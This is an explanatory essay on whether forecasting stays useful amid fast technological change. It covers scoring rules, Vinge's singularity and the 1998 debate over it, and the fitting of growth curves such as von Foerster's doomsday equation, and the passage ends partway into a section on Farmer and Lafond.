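# Forecasting when technology changes fast, and what a small advantage over the crowd is worth

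## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

Forecasting means saying beforehand what will happen, or how likely it is, in terms that later events can confirm or contradict. Weather services, central banks and bookmakers all do it, and for most of them the future resembles the past closely enough for old records to guide new forecasts. New technology can make those records less reliable, because an invention can change the thing someone is trying to forecast. Many people now expect machines smarter than humans to change many things at once. People have long disputed how much forecasting can still do under such conditions, and artificial intelligence (AI) has given the question practical importance.

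Two claims dominate the dispute. One is that fast technological change makes forecasting useless. The other is that a forecaster never needed to be right in any absolute sense, and gains by being slightly more accurate than everyone else. Both could be true, though people tend to present them as rivals, because a very inaccurate forecaster may still be more accurate than others. Whether the claims conflict depends on what "useless" means.

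### The claim that fast change makes forecasting useless

The economist Tyler Cowen gave a blunt version in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come, and that nobody today is good at predicting the medium- or long-term results of a radical new technology. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means regarding every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He thinks people can predict the short term, though imperfectly, so his claim is about the *horizon*, the time between a forecast and the event it is about.

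A late-1990s column in The Independent, *Technology is moving so fast that we can no longer reliably predict*, put the limit of reliable prediction much closer, at a few years. The columnist's main example is travel. Somebody in 1700, guessing how people would cross North America in 1800, would have said "by horse" and been right. Somebody in 1900 would have had to foresee the car, the jet and the robot tram to describe the columnist's trip from San Francisco to Atlanta.

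These examples show that people failed to describe the future in advance, but not that all their guesses were equally bad. A person in 1900 who gave passenger flight a one-in-five chance within the century would have made a much better forecast than someone who gave it one in a thousand, even though neither could have described a jet. Cowen also relies on some forecasts being better than others when he predicts in his post that AI will very likely overturn most existing arrangements and that the good from radical technological change will considerably outweigh the bad.

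### The claim that a small advantage is enough

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, put the opposing view in a two-minute essay, *Precognition*. Crawford (2021) concedes that predicting the future is almost impossible but says it is unnecessary, because most people are slow to notice and accept change. He argues that whoever sees the present sooner, and acts on it, has something "almost as good as seeing the future".

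Crawford's historical case is the physicist Leo Szilard, who took an empty train from Berlin to Vienna around April 1, 1933. The next day the same train was overcrowded, and the Nazis stopped it at the frontier and interrogated everyone on board. Szilard concluded that you don't have to be much cleverer than other people to succeed: "you just have to be one day earlier." Crawford's modern case is his own. He began taking precautions against covid in late February 2020, about three weeks before the official lockdowns, because he was following people who were even further ahead. Those people knew only that the chance of a pandemic was at least 10%, at a time when most people had not considered it at all.

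The essay offers advice but little evidence. Both stories are about someone who was early and turned out to be right. The essay omits people who fled or stocked up before a disaster that never came, so we can't tell how often being early helps. The stories also concern changes already under way, over days or weeks, a range that Cowen exempts. The two men hardly disagree about the long term.

The economist Robin Hanson had already applied the idea to forecasts a century ahead. In a mailing-list message titled *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson (1998) answered a correspondent who held that, if greater-than-human intelligence arrives before 2098, a forecast about that year made in 1998 is no better than one made in 1898. Hanson replied that a forecaster only needs to assign a higher probability to what turns out to be the right answer, even if he can't safely rule anything out. He listed quantities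 on which his forecasts would differ from those of an ancestor in 1898, including the number of their descendants in 2098, the descendants' median body mass and their age at death. Even if everything learned since 1898 has only made the modern forecaster less sure, Hanson counts that as an improvement, because spreading probability over a wider range makes him more likely to have put some weight on the truth.

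The argument assumes a rational forecaster, as Hanson says, and it holds only on average. If life in 2098 turns out just as the ancestor expected, the ancestor's narrower range will have done better. More seriously, the argument doesn't establish how large the improvement is, and an advantage too small to detect or use would not persuade a sceptic.

### What "useless" could mean

A sceptic may mean that forecasts are no better than chance. Many people take this from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied 27,450 predictions by 284 experts. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, summarises his finding as performance no better than random guessing, with celebrity experts tending to do worse and humbler ones slightly better. Testing this claim requires a set of forecasts, their outcomes and a definition of chance. Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities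 and collect scores, has a Baseline score that compares forecasts with a flat prior, which gives every outcome equal probability. Metaculus says this is pretty easy to beat. The base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, is harder to beat.

"Useless" may also mean no better than what everyone already believes. Somebody who copies a market price may do much better than chance and still add nothing. To test for this, we need the *crowd's* forecast on the same question at the same time. The crowd is whatever forecast a person is trying to beat, such as a market price, a website's aggregate, the median of a group of experts, or common opinion. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, compares each new forecast's score with the score of the median of the preceding 11 forecasts from different people. The choice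 of crowd matters a good deal. Crawford's crowd was common opinion in February 2020, which was probably far easier to beat than the price of a heavily traded share.

The remaining meaning is that forecasts don't help anyone make decisions. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) called the match between forecasts and observations "quality" and the benefit to people who act on the forecasts "value". Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that a forecast has no value of its own and gains it only by influencing what somebody does. According to *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a user does best to take protective action whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. If protection costs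 100 and would prevent a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 10%. Correctly raising a forecast from 2% to 15% then changes what the user should do, while correctly raising it from 40% to 60% does not, even though the correction is larger. Testing whether forecasts help decisions therefore requires information about costs, losses and available actions that an accuracy score doesn't include.

The answer can also depend on who uses the forecast. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction, because they owe the public a justification for burdensome restrictions. They allow that the same estimates may help companies and other private decision makers.

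Ignorance alone doesn't settle a decision either. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accused Cowen of reasoning from "nobody can predict this" to "it will be fine". Alexander is right that this step is invalid, though the accusation is a little unfair because Cowen gives other reasons for going ahead with AI, such as his belief that the old stability is ending anyway. Alexander says that someone with no information about a yes-or-no statement should give it a 50% probability, and that anyone who prefers another number needs to give an argument for it.

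### What a forecast has to contain

Most of these tests require a *probability forecast*, which is a number between 0% and 100% for how likely an event is, and a rule for deciding later whether the event happened. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tests AI systems on such questions. A typical one is how likely it is, on 1 July 2026, that the first estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The statistics office's release of 13 August settles the question, so the horizon is about six weeks.

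Probability forecasts can be judged on calibration and resolution. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events he gives a 70% chance will happen. *Resolution* is the ability to give different probabilities to events that turn out differently. A forecaster who gives the base rate every day is calibrated but has no resolution. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), by Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, tabulates 85 forecasts of rain. Rain followed only half of the forecasts that put its chance at 80% or more, so the forecaster was overconfident. But it followed only 7% of those below 20%, so he clearly had some ability to tell when rain was more likely.

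Calibration is especially important for decisions that depend on whether a probability crosses a threshold. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* points out that an overconfident forecaster can still score well by separating the events that happen from those that do not. A user who weighs the consequences of acting against these overconfident probabilities will act at the wrong times.

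### Two scores and one event

The *Brier score* is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Somebody who always answers 50% gets 0.25, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, uses as its baseline. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his numbers are twice as large.) The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the extremes as 0 for 100% on the right outcome and minus infinity for 0% on it.

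Suppose three people give an event 50%, 60% and 90%.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |

When the event happens, the person who said 90% does better on both scores. Both scores are also strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating what he or she really believes (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Brier warned that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

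Yet the win is weak evidence of who had the best probability. If the true chance was 60%, the forecaster who said 90% would win six times in ten. Over many such events, though, that forecaster would average a Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.24 for the one who said 60% and the 0.25 for the one who said 50%. The worst of the three forecasts is therefore the most likely to win on any single event. Small advantages are even harder to detect. Saying 60% beats saying 50% by 0.01 on average here, but on each event the difference is either a gain of 0.09 or a loss of 0.11, so luck affects a single result about ten times as much as skill does. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes the same problem in the football tournaments of the mathematics department at York, where everyone submits probabilities for each match and the organisers want to know whether the winner was good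 or lucky.

### Why a raw score needs a comparison

In the example somebody knew the true chance. In life nobody does, and a little algebra shows what can still be learned. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is *irreducible uncertainty*, the error that no forecaster could remove with any information available beforehand. It is largest when p is 50%. The second part is the forecaster's own error. A raw score combines the two. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare-event question perfectly but does no better than the base rate on the coin tosses, and averages about 0.125. Another does no better than the base rate on the rare events but improves from 0.25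 to 0.15 on the coin tosses, and averages about 0.1. The second looks clearly better, although the first predicted half the questions perfectly.

Counting right answers is a worse measure. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the significance of an 85% hit rate depends entirely on how hard the questions were, and that even 100% is unimpressive if the questions were about whether the sun would rise. Brier addressed this by scoring the base rate alongside the forecaster. In a set of ten rain forecasts, his forecaster scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, while a constant forecast of 30%, the frequency with which it did rain, would have scored 0.42. The forecaster's score was therefore a little over halfway from the base rate's score to a perfect score of 0. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes how ForecastBench, a running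 test of AI forecasters, also adjusts for difficulty by subtracting an estimate of it for each question.

Comparing two people on identical questions is cleaner, because p(1 − p) is then the same for both and cancels when we subtract one score from the other. David Aldous built on this in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) to show that a long tournament reveals who estimates the true probabilities better, even when those probabilities are completely unknown. The tournament measures *relative accuracy*, which is how much closer one forecaster's probabilities come to what happens than the crowd's do. The size of that advantage on the questions at stake is the forecaster's *edge*. The raw score measures *absolute accuracy*, which is how close the probabilities come to what happens, but it is much harder to tell how much of the remaining error is the forecaster's fault. *Gambling under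 unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) calls estimating this a "deep" question.

If new technology makes the world harder to predict, everyone's scores get worse, even those of forecasters who are as skilled as before. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations cannot be compared directly, because weather, for example, is more predictable in some places and seasons than in others. A run of bad scores during a technological upheaval is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has lost their edge over the crowd. Testing that requires comparing their scores with the crowd's on the same questions.

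## Whether a singularity would put an end to prediction

The most radical claim against forecasting is that nobody can know anything beyond some date, which would leave every forecaster no better than someone guessing. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave this claim its best-known form and popularized the term *singularity*, which here means a period of extremely rapid change brought about by greater-than-human intelligence. Authors disagree about whether such a period must be unpredictable to count as a singularity.

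### Vinge's three steps

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, began by claiming that people would soon create superhuman intelligence. It might emerge in computers, in large networks of computers, in people working very closely with machines, or in human brains improved by biologists. The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Extrapolating from that trend, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

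His second step was that greater intelligence would make progress faster. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can imagine the results of an action before trying it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could simulate results much faster than humans would speed up progress again, and they could use that speed to design still more intelligent machines. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes this step, arguing that research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out and that machines doing research would face the same problem.

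Vinge then concluded that the old models of the world would stop working. His evidence came largely from science fiction, his own trade. Writers who tried to work out in detail what technology might do had once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead. Now their extrapolations reached the unknowable much sooner, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an online article on reasoning about smarter minds, reprints Vinge's account of his own attempt to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

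A story is a demanding kind of forecast, though, because it needs characters with motives and scenes from their lives. A writer who can't supply those may still have a good idea of whether the population will grow or shrink.

### Three arguments for a wall

People who expect a singularity to end prediction tend to combine three arguments that support different conclusions. One is that a lesser mind cannot foresee the choices of a greater one. This applies only to some of the minds Vinge considered. He separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different kind, and doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran for a thousand dog years. A human mind running a million times faster would make recognisably human choices, but so many per day that they would be hard to keep up with, though not necessarily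 hard to understand.

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. The claim about future knowledge is close to a point of logic, since anyone who could state next century's physics in full today would already know it.

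Popper's argument applies equally in any period, with or without superhuman minds, so it cannot show that prediction will stop at a particular date. Popper also accepted that some predictions are possible, such as economists' predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. And people can forecast things about a discovery other than its content. Thorstad reports that the number of drugs American regulators approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Nobody in 1960 could have described the drugs of 1990 without inventing them, but somebody who noticed the decline early could have made a decent guess at how many would be approved per billion dollars.

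The last argument is that faster change adds more unknowns to each calendar year. Suppose change becomes ten times faster on a certain date. A forecast made two years before that date, about a time three years after it, has to cover two ordinary years and three fast ones, or as much change as 32 ordinary years would bring. Somebody who could forecast five years ahead in ordinary times could forecast only six months ahead in the fast period. Eugene Leitl, the correspondent for whom Hanson drew up his list of quantities for 2098, called this a "shrinking window of predictability".

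Forecasts always get harder the further ahead they reach, so Hanson reasonably asked Leitl why passing some special date should make them harder still. Faster change is a partial answer, because the amount of change between forecast and event matters more than the number of years. But it would make what people can know decline more steeply, without creating a point at which they know nothing. The decline could still be very steep. Vinge thought that developments once expected in "a million years" would probably happen within a century.

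### The replies of 1998

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of a singularity. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and anyone could then join a two-week discussion on the Extropians mailing list, as Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge was used to hearing people doubt that machines could ever match humans, but he noticed that these critics most often objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

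The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people used "singularity" for at least three things: extremely fast change, the arrival of superintelligence, and unpredictability. He thought the first two could happen without the third, and regretted that some people had built unpredictability into the definition, because it discouraged them from thinking further. Taken strictly, he said, the claim of unpredictability means that it is impossible to know anything about the world afterwards, which is much stronger than saying that we know little about it now. Anyone who believed that would have no reason to try to steer the outcome, because no action could have foreseeable effects after the singularity.

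Bostrom's point doesn't refute unpredictability, since we might live in a world that nobody can steer. People who prefer the world they know to one they can know nothing about could also still have a reason to delay a singularity. But the point is a problem for Vinge, who wanted to influence the outcome, because two of his remarks make sense only if some actions have better prospects than others. In 1993 he wrote that people had the freedom to set the initial conditions and could make things go less badly, though it might be unclear which nudge was the right one. In 1998 he added that if the transition was slow, speculating about superhumans would be a matter of life and death.

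Hanson rejected the comparison behind the lesser-mind argument, in which Vinge likened people facing superhumans to goldfish facing people. Goldfish fail to understand us, he replied, because they seem to have no abstract understanding of anything. Humans have general language and several sciences of the mind, and they work in groups to manage systems that no single member understands. He therefore expected our view of the future to fade into a fog of possibilities, as it always has, though he allowed that new kinds of mind might thicken the fog somewhat.

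Hanson gave reasons to think that people could follow an explanation of a superhuman mind, and Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. But people who could follow the explanation might still be unable to forecast, because forecasting requires them to work something out before anyone explains it. Many students, for example, can follow a proof that they would never have found.

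In the list discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney questioned the comparison with animals, noting that insects predict humans fairly well on the few matters that concern them. Butterflies avoid us, and lice and cockroaches have done well by living with us. Perhaps people could likewise predict the parts of superhuman behaviour that affected them most. The example is weaker than it looks, because natural selection fitted insects to humans over many generations, and we don't count the species that predicted humans badly and died out. People forecasting the first superhuman minds would not have had generations to adapt to them.

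If Hanson is right about the fog, his argument about 2098 applies, and a forecaster can do better than others without ruling anything out. Suppose some aspect of the world could turn out in 100 ways. An agnostic gives each a probability of 1%. Another forecaster finds 25 of them somewhat more plausible, so she gives each of those 2% and each of the other 75 two-thirds of 1%. She still considers every outcome very unlikely, as Cowen recommends. Yet if the truth falls among her 25 half the time, her log score will beat the agnostic's by about 0.14 on average. She scores better on average as long as the truth falls among her 25 more than about 37% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

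Below 37% she would have done better to stay agnostic, so Hanson's argument does require some information about what comes after a singularity, though not much. To show that a singularity would completely block prediction, Vinge would have had to show that nobody can sort the possibilities into more and less likely ones even slightly better than chance.

### What Vinge gave up

Vinge did not try to show this. He restated his claim in what he called its mild form, that superhuman intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and he thought this very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but he found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, while far more powerful unconscious processes gave it extraordinarily good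 intuitions.

Vinge (1998) also ranked scenarios in *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list. His first was a very rapid takeoff arising from computing spread finely across many small systems. His second was that no singularity happens, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. He joked that betting on such things was foolish. The ranking mostly concerns how the transition would begin, so he could have given it and still believed that prediction would become impossible at some later point.

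With the new wording, Vinge concedes the point, because he claims only a difference of degree. Something can be less understandable than the printing press was and still be partly understandable, and then some people may understand it better than others. That leaves him no general reason to say that a forecaster could not have an advantage.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted the milder wording and said the remaining disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of technological progress. Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson took him to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and thought history was evidence against this. Progress had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years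 although brains had not become faster, and during the twentieth century computers became much faster but progress did not speed up much. Finney answered that the total power of computers might still have been too small to make a difference.

Vinge did not defend his timing in any detail. Hanson, replying in *Singularity* (1998), complained that the concept now amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans." That is a little harsh, because if a billion years' worth of change did arrive within a few years, prediction would be so hard that most forecasters could do no better than if it were impossible. But that conclusion rests on a forecast about speed, which people can dispute with evidence, and no longer on a general limit to what a human mind can know.

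### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Chess can be used to test the claim that a lesser mind can foresee nothing about a greater one. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, had good reason to expect it to beat most people, though they could not have guessed its moves during a game. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains, anyone who could guess them would play at least as well as Deep Blue, simply by making the same moves.

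The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also took part in the 1998 exchange, calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*. As a player gets stronger than us, we become less sure of its next move and more sure of how the game will end. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary rival called RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down your probabilities for Deep Blue's next move. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each of them 5%, which is well calibrated but has no resolution. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance against RandomBlue.

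When RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it picked a poor move by chance, and you expect to win sooner. When Deep Blue makes one, you conclude that you missed something and become less hopeful of winning, because you know that Deep Blue selects moves because they lead to a win. Your list of move probabilities leaves out that fact.

A reader of Arbital's article on Vinge's Principle objected that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program by hand. That is true, though it would take impossibly long. The limit on prediction therefore comes from a shortage of time and computing power, which a second copy of the machine would largely remove. The limit also disappears in games so simple that people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses.

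So the lesser-mind argument fails as a general rule, but the chess forecast depends on information that may be missing elsewhere. We know that Deep Blue plays to win, because its programmers built it to do so and its games bear this out. We also know that it is stronger than its opponent. If two programs were equally strong, their superhuman skill would not help us pick the winner. Chess also has fixed rules and a definite end, which a society lacks.

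### What people could forecast about the world afterwards

Physical limits are the closest equivalent to the rules of chess. Deep Blue could not move a rook diagonally, however well it played, and no mind can do what physics forbids. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 commentators, observed that people can discover such limits long before they can describe the technologies that will run into them. In 1982, for example, physicists used only principles known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that even superhumans could not reach. Leitl objected, in his exchange with Hanson, that known physical law excludes too little to be of much use. He had a point, since knowing that nothing travels faster than light doesn't help a forecaster predict whether anyone will want to travel.

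In his boldest example from 1998, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation, spreading through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The speed limit is about as secure as a forecast can be, but the colonisation is less certain because it assumes that the superintelligence wants more matter and energy and that nothing prevents it from getting them. The first assumption is reasonable, since resources help with almost any goal. Similarly, Arbital suggests that someone who found a vast alien machine with superconducting cables could infer that it moved power around efficiently, without knowing what the power was for.

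But astronomers have seen no sign of superintelligences, which gives some reason to doubt Bostrom's prediction. They probably would have if superintelligences had arisen often and had always expanded, so either superintelligences are very rare or some of them don't expand. Vinge thought that intelligent species destroying themselves explained the lack of evidence better than the singularity did. The prediction would also be difficult to score, because Bostrom gave no date.

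Bostrom's second example was competition. He argued that if several independent superintelligences compete, economic rationality should make parts of their behaviour predictable. A company that wastes money tends to lose ground to one that doesn't, whoever runs them, and the same pressure might apply to much cleverer competitors. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on there being several competitors. Bostrom himself suspected that there might not be, and a single dominant superintelligence would be under no such pressure. Even with many, the pressure would need time to weed out the wasteful, and we couldn't infer from it what the survivors would make.

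Bostrom's third example was goals. He reasoned that a superintelligence would be very good at achieving its goals and would not change its most basic values, which would be those of its creators unless they made a serious mistake. Anyone who knew what the creators valued could then predict the broad shape of the result. Like the chess argument, this one depends on how well we know the goal. Deep Blue's programmers could check its goal by watching it play thousands of games, but the creators of a superintelligence might discover its goal only after it had acted. Thorstad reports that by 2014 Bostrom was describing machines that could make humanity extinct or irrelevant if things went badly, which suggests that he no longer thought of a serious mistake as a remote possibility.

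He also conceded in 1998 that knowing a superintelligence's goal might not help a forecaster much. Even if the goal were as much pleasure as possible in the universe, a forecaster would still find it hard to work out what arrangement of matter would achieve that, let alone what living in such a universe would be like.

This is why forecasts of means remain so weak, even where forecasts of goals are good. Forecasting means is like forecasting a chess player's individual moves. Dates are no easier to forecast. Someone who is certain that Deep Blue will win still doesn't know whether it will take 30 moves or 60, and can't learn from chess when a stronger player will first appear.

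Daily life may be the hardest to forecast, because the questions themselves could stop making sense. In the later posts by Finney and colleagues, Vinge defended the word "singularity" partly by arguing that the change might not leave the same persons in existence. He noted that an embryo becomes a child, but it would be strange to call the child merely an enhanced embryo. If minds could merge and divide as computer processes do, several quantities on Hanson's list for 2098, such as a person's number of descendants and age at death, might have no definite value. Leitl similarly objected to Hanson's belief that experts in banking and art know things relevant to the distant future, since there might be no banking or art. A forecaster can allow for this by giving some probability to a question becoming meaningless, but if it does, nobody will be able to settle whose forecast of the answer was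 better.

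## Why growth curves reveal little about the date and size of a transition

Forecasters usually estimate how fast change will come from how fast it has come so far. Vinge did this with computer hardware, and many others have since done something similar. They plot a quantity over time, such as population or the price of a chip, fit a curve to the points and extend it. This works well if they know which curve the quantity follows, but early in a transition, when a forecast would be most useful, it is rarely possible to tell from the points which one it is.

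### Three curves that start alike

In *exponential* growth, a quantity y grows at a constant percentage rate k:

dy/dt = ky, so y = y₀e^(kt)

It doubles at equal intervals, about every 69 years at 1% a year, and never becomes infinite. In *hyperbolic* growth, the percentage rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself:

dy/dt = cy², so y = 1/(c(T − t))

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and y becomes infinite at date T. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, in a stricter sense than Vinge's. In *logistic* growth, the percentage rate falls as the quantity approaches a ceiling L:

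dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L), so y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

This curve is S-shaped. It climbs fastest at the turning point t₀, when y is half the ceiling.

Suppose a quantity stands at 100 and is growing by 1% a year. An exponential curve, a hyperbola that becomes infinite 100 years from now, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 300 can all fit those numbers.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
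|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 111 | 111 | 110 |
| 20 | 122 | 125 | 121 |
| 50 | 165 | 200 | 154 |
| 90 | 246 | 1,000 | 198 |
| 99 | 269 | 10,000 | 206 |
| 200 | 739 | none | 273 |

After ten years the hyperbola and the logistic curve are within 1% of each other, and measurement errors of a few per cent would hide the difference for another decade. By year 90 the hyperbola is five times as high as the logistic curve.

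Tiny errors in the early points can decide which curve fits best, so choosing the best fit doesn't solve the problem. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1998 experiment in which Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam generated data from known curves and found that goodness of fit was a poor guide to which curve had produced the data.

### The ceiling and the turning point

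Forecasters like logistic curves because most growth eventually meets a limit, as when an epidemic runs out of people to infect. They most want to know the ceiling and the turning point, and Sandberg and colleagues explain why early data reveal so little about either. While the current level y is small compared with the ceiling L, the factor 1 − y/L is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. Forecasters can therefore estimate the growth rate from the early points, but those points would look nearly the same whether the ceiling were ten times or a hundred times the current level.

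The problem is worse if the curve is not exactly logistic. The paper describes a family of S-curves that grow exponentially to half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. With such a curve, infinitely many perfect measurements from the exponential part would contain no information about the ceiling. Something similar could happen with a new product if its first buyers behave differently from everyone else, because all the early data come from them. The paper illustrates this with a simulated epidemic in a population divided into groups of 10% and 90%. Two quite different combinations of immunity and incubation period produced the same case numbers for 18 days before the numbers diverged sharply.

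In another simulation, Sandberg and colleagues let a disease spread and fitted a new logistic curve as the cases accumulated. The real turning point came at about time 20. Until then, the fits kept placing it close to the date of the forecast, so someone relying on them would have repeatedly announced that growth was about to slow. Real forecasters have also predicted peaks too early. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have been predicting an imminent peak ever since, while production kept rising. A paper of July 2020 forecast that covid would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases.

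The paper also tests how well early points determine the ceiling. The researchers took five noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last of them when the curve had reached 27% of that ceiling, and estimated the ceiling from them. Over 500 repetitions the estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the researchers supplied the true growth rate. These averages overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The average of that range is 1, so somebody who ignored the data would have got exactly the right answer. The researchers also warn that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger than the average of 500 suggests, and a forecaster of a real transition gets only one trial.

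They advise treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, because such estimates tend to be about twice the current level, whatever the true ceiling is. The estimate may instead be too high if there is reason to think growth meets resistance very early. Knowing the ceiling from another source is much better. A disease, for example, can't infect more people than exist, and a product can't reach more than 100% of households. But few people would claim to know the ceiling for machine intelligence.

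### The population that was due to become infinite

A hyperbola has no ceiling to estimate, but it has a date. In Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, three researchers at the University of Illinois calculated such a date for the human population. Biologists usually expected crowding to slow a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people. Fitting this model to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, gave

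N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the hyperbola above. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026.

The curve fit the estimates well, typically to within about 7%, over two thousand years that included several technological revolutions. The paper gives the date a margin of 5.5 years either way and claims that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

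*No Vacancy* (2007), a short piece on the curiosities website Futility Closet, says that von Foerster was joking but had a point. Von Foerster's paper did have a serious purpose. It aimed to persuade people to control population growth, which it estimated would require roughly halving the birth rate. The table compares the equation with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Equation | Actual |
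|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| Mid-2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years the equation's forecasts were, if anything, too low. The mathematician Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the equation in 1994, halfway to doomsday. A forecast made with it in 1960 would have been only about 6% too low for 1990, but more than three times the actual population for 2020. On the predicted doomsday in 2026, there were about 8.3 billion people.

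Anyone comparing growth rates could have seen by the late 1970s that the equation was failing, but the population totals seemed to support it until the mid-1990s. To stay on the curve, the population had to grow by 1.7% in 1968 and by 3.0% in 1994. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the late 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5% by 1994. The totals didn't reveal the failure sooner because the population had earlier grown faster than the equation required, and the resulting lead took about two decades to disappear.

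Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributes the failure to a broken feedback loop, in which more people had produced more technology, which had supported more people. Then birth rates fell for reasons the equation did not include, so population growth slowed even though technology kept improving. He suggests that AI might restore the loop, because money could then buy more researchers.

The margin of 5.5 years assumed that the curve was right and covered only the uncertainty about the date. The increasing precision from Charlemagne to Napoleon depended on the same assumption. Each later forecaster would have extended the same curve over a shorter distance, so their dates would have converged even if the curve was about to fail.

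### How errors grow with the horizon

If trends are never exact, a forecaster needs to know how far off to expect to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for technologies that become cheaper at a roughly constant percentage rate. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. Every year it changes by an average amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K:

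y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock

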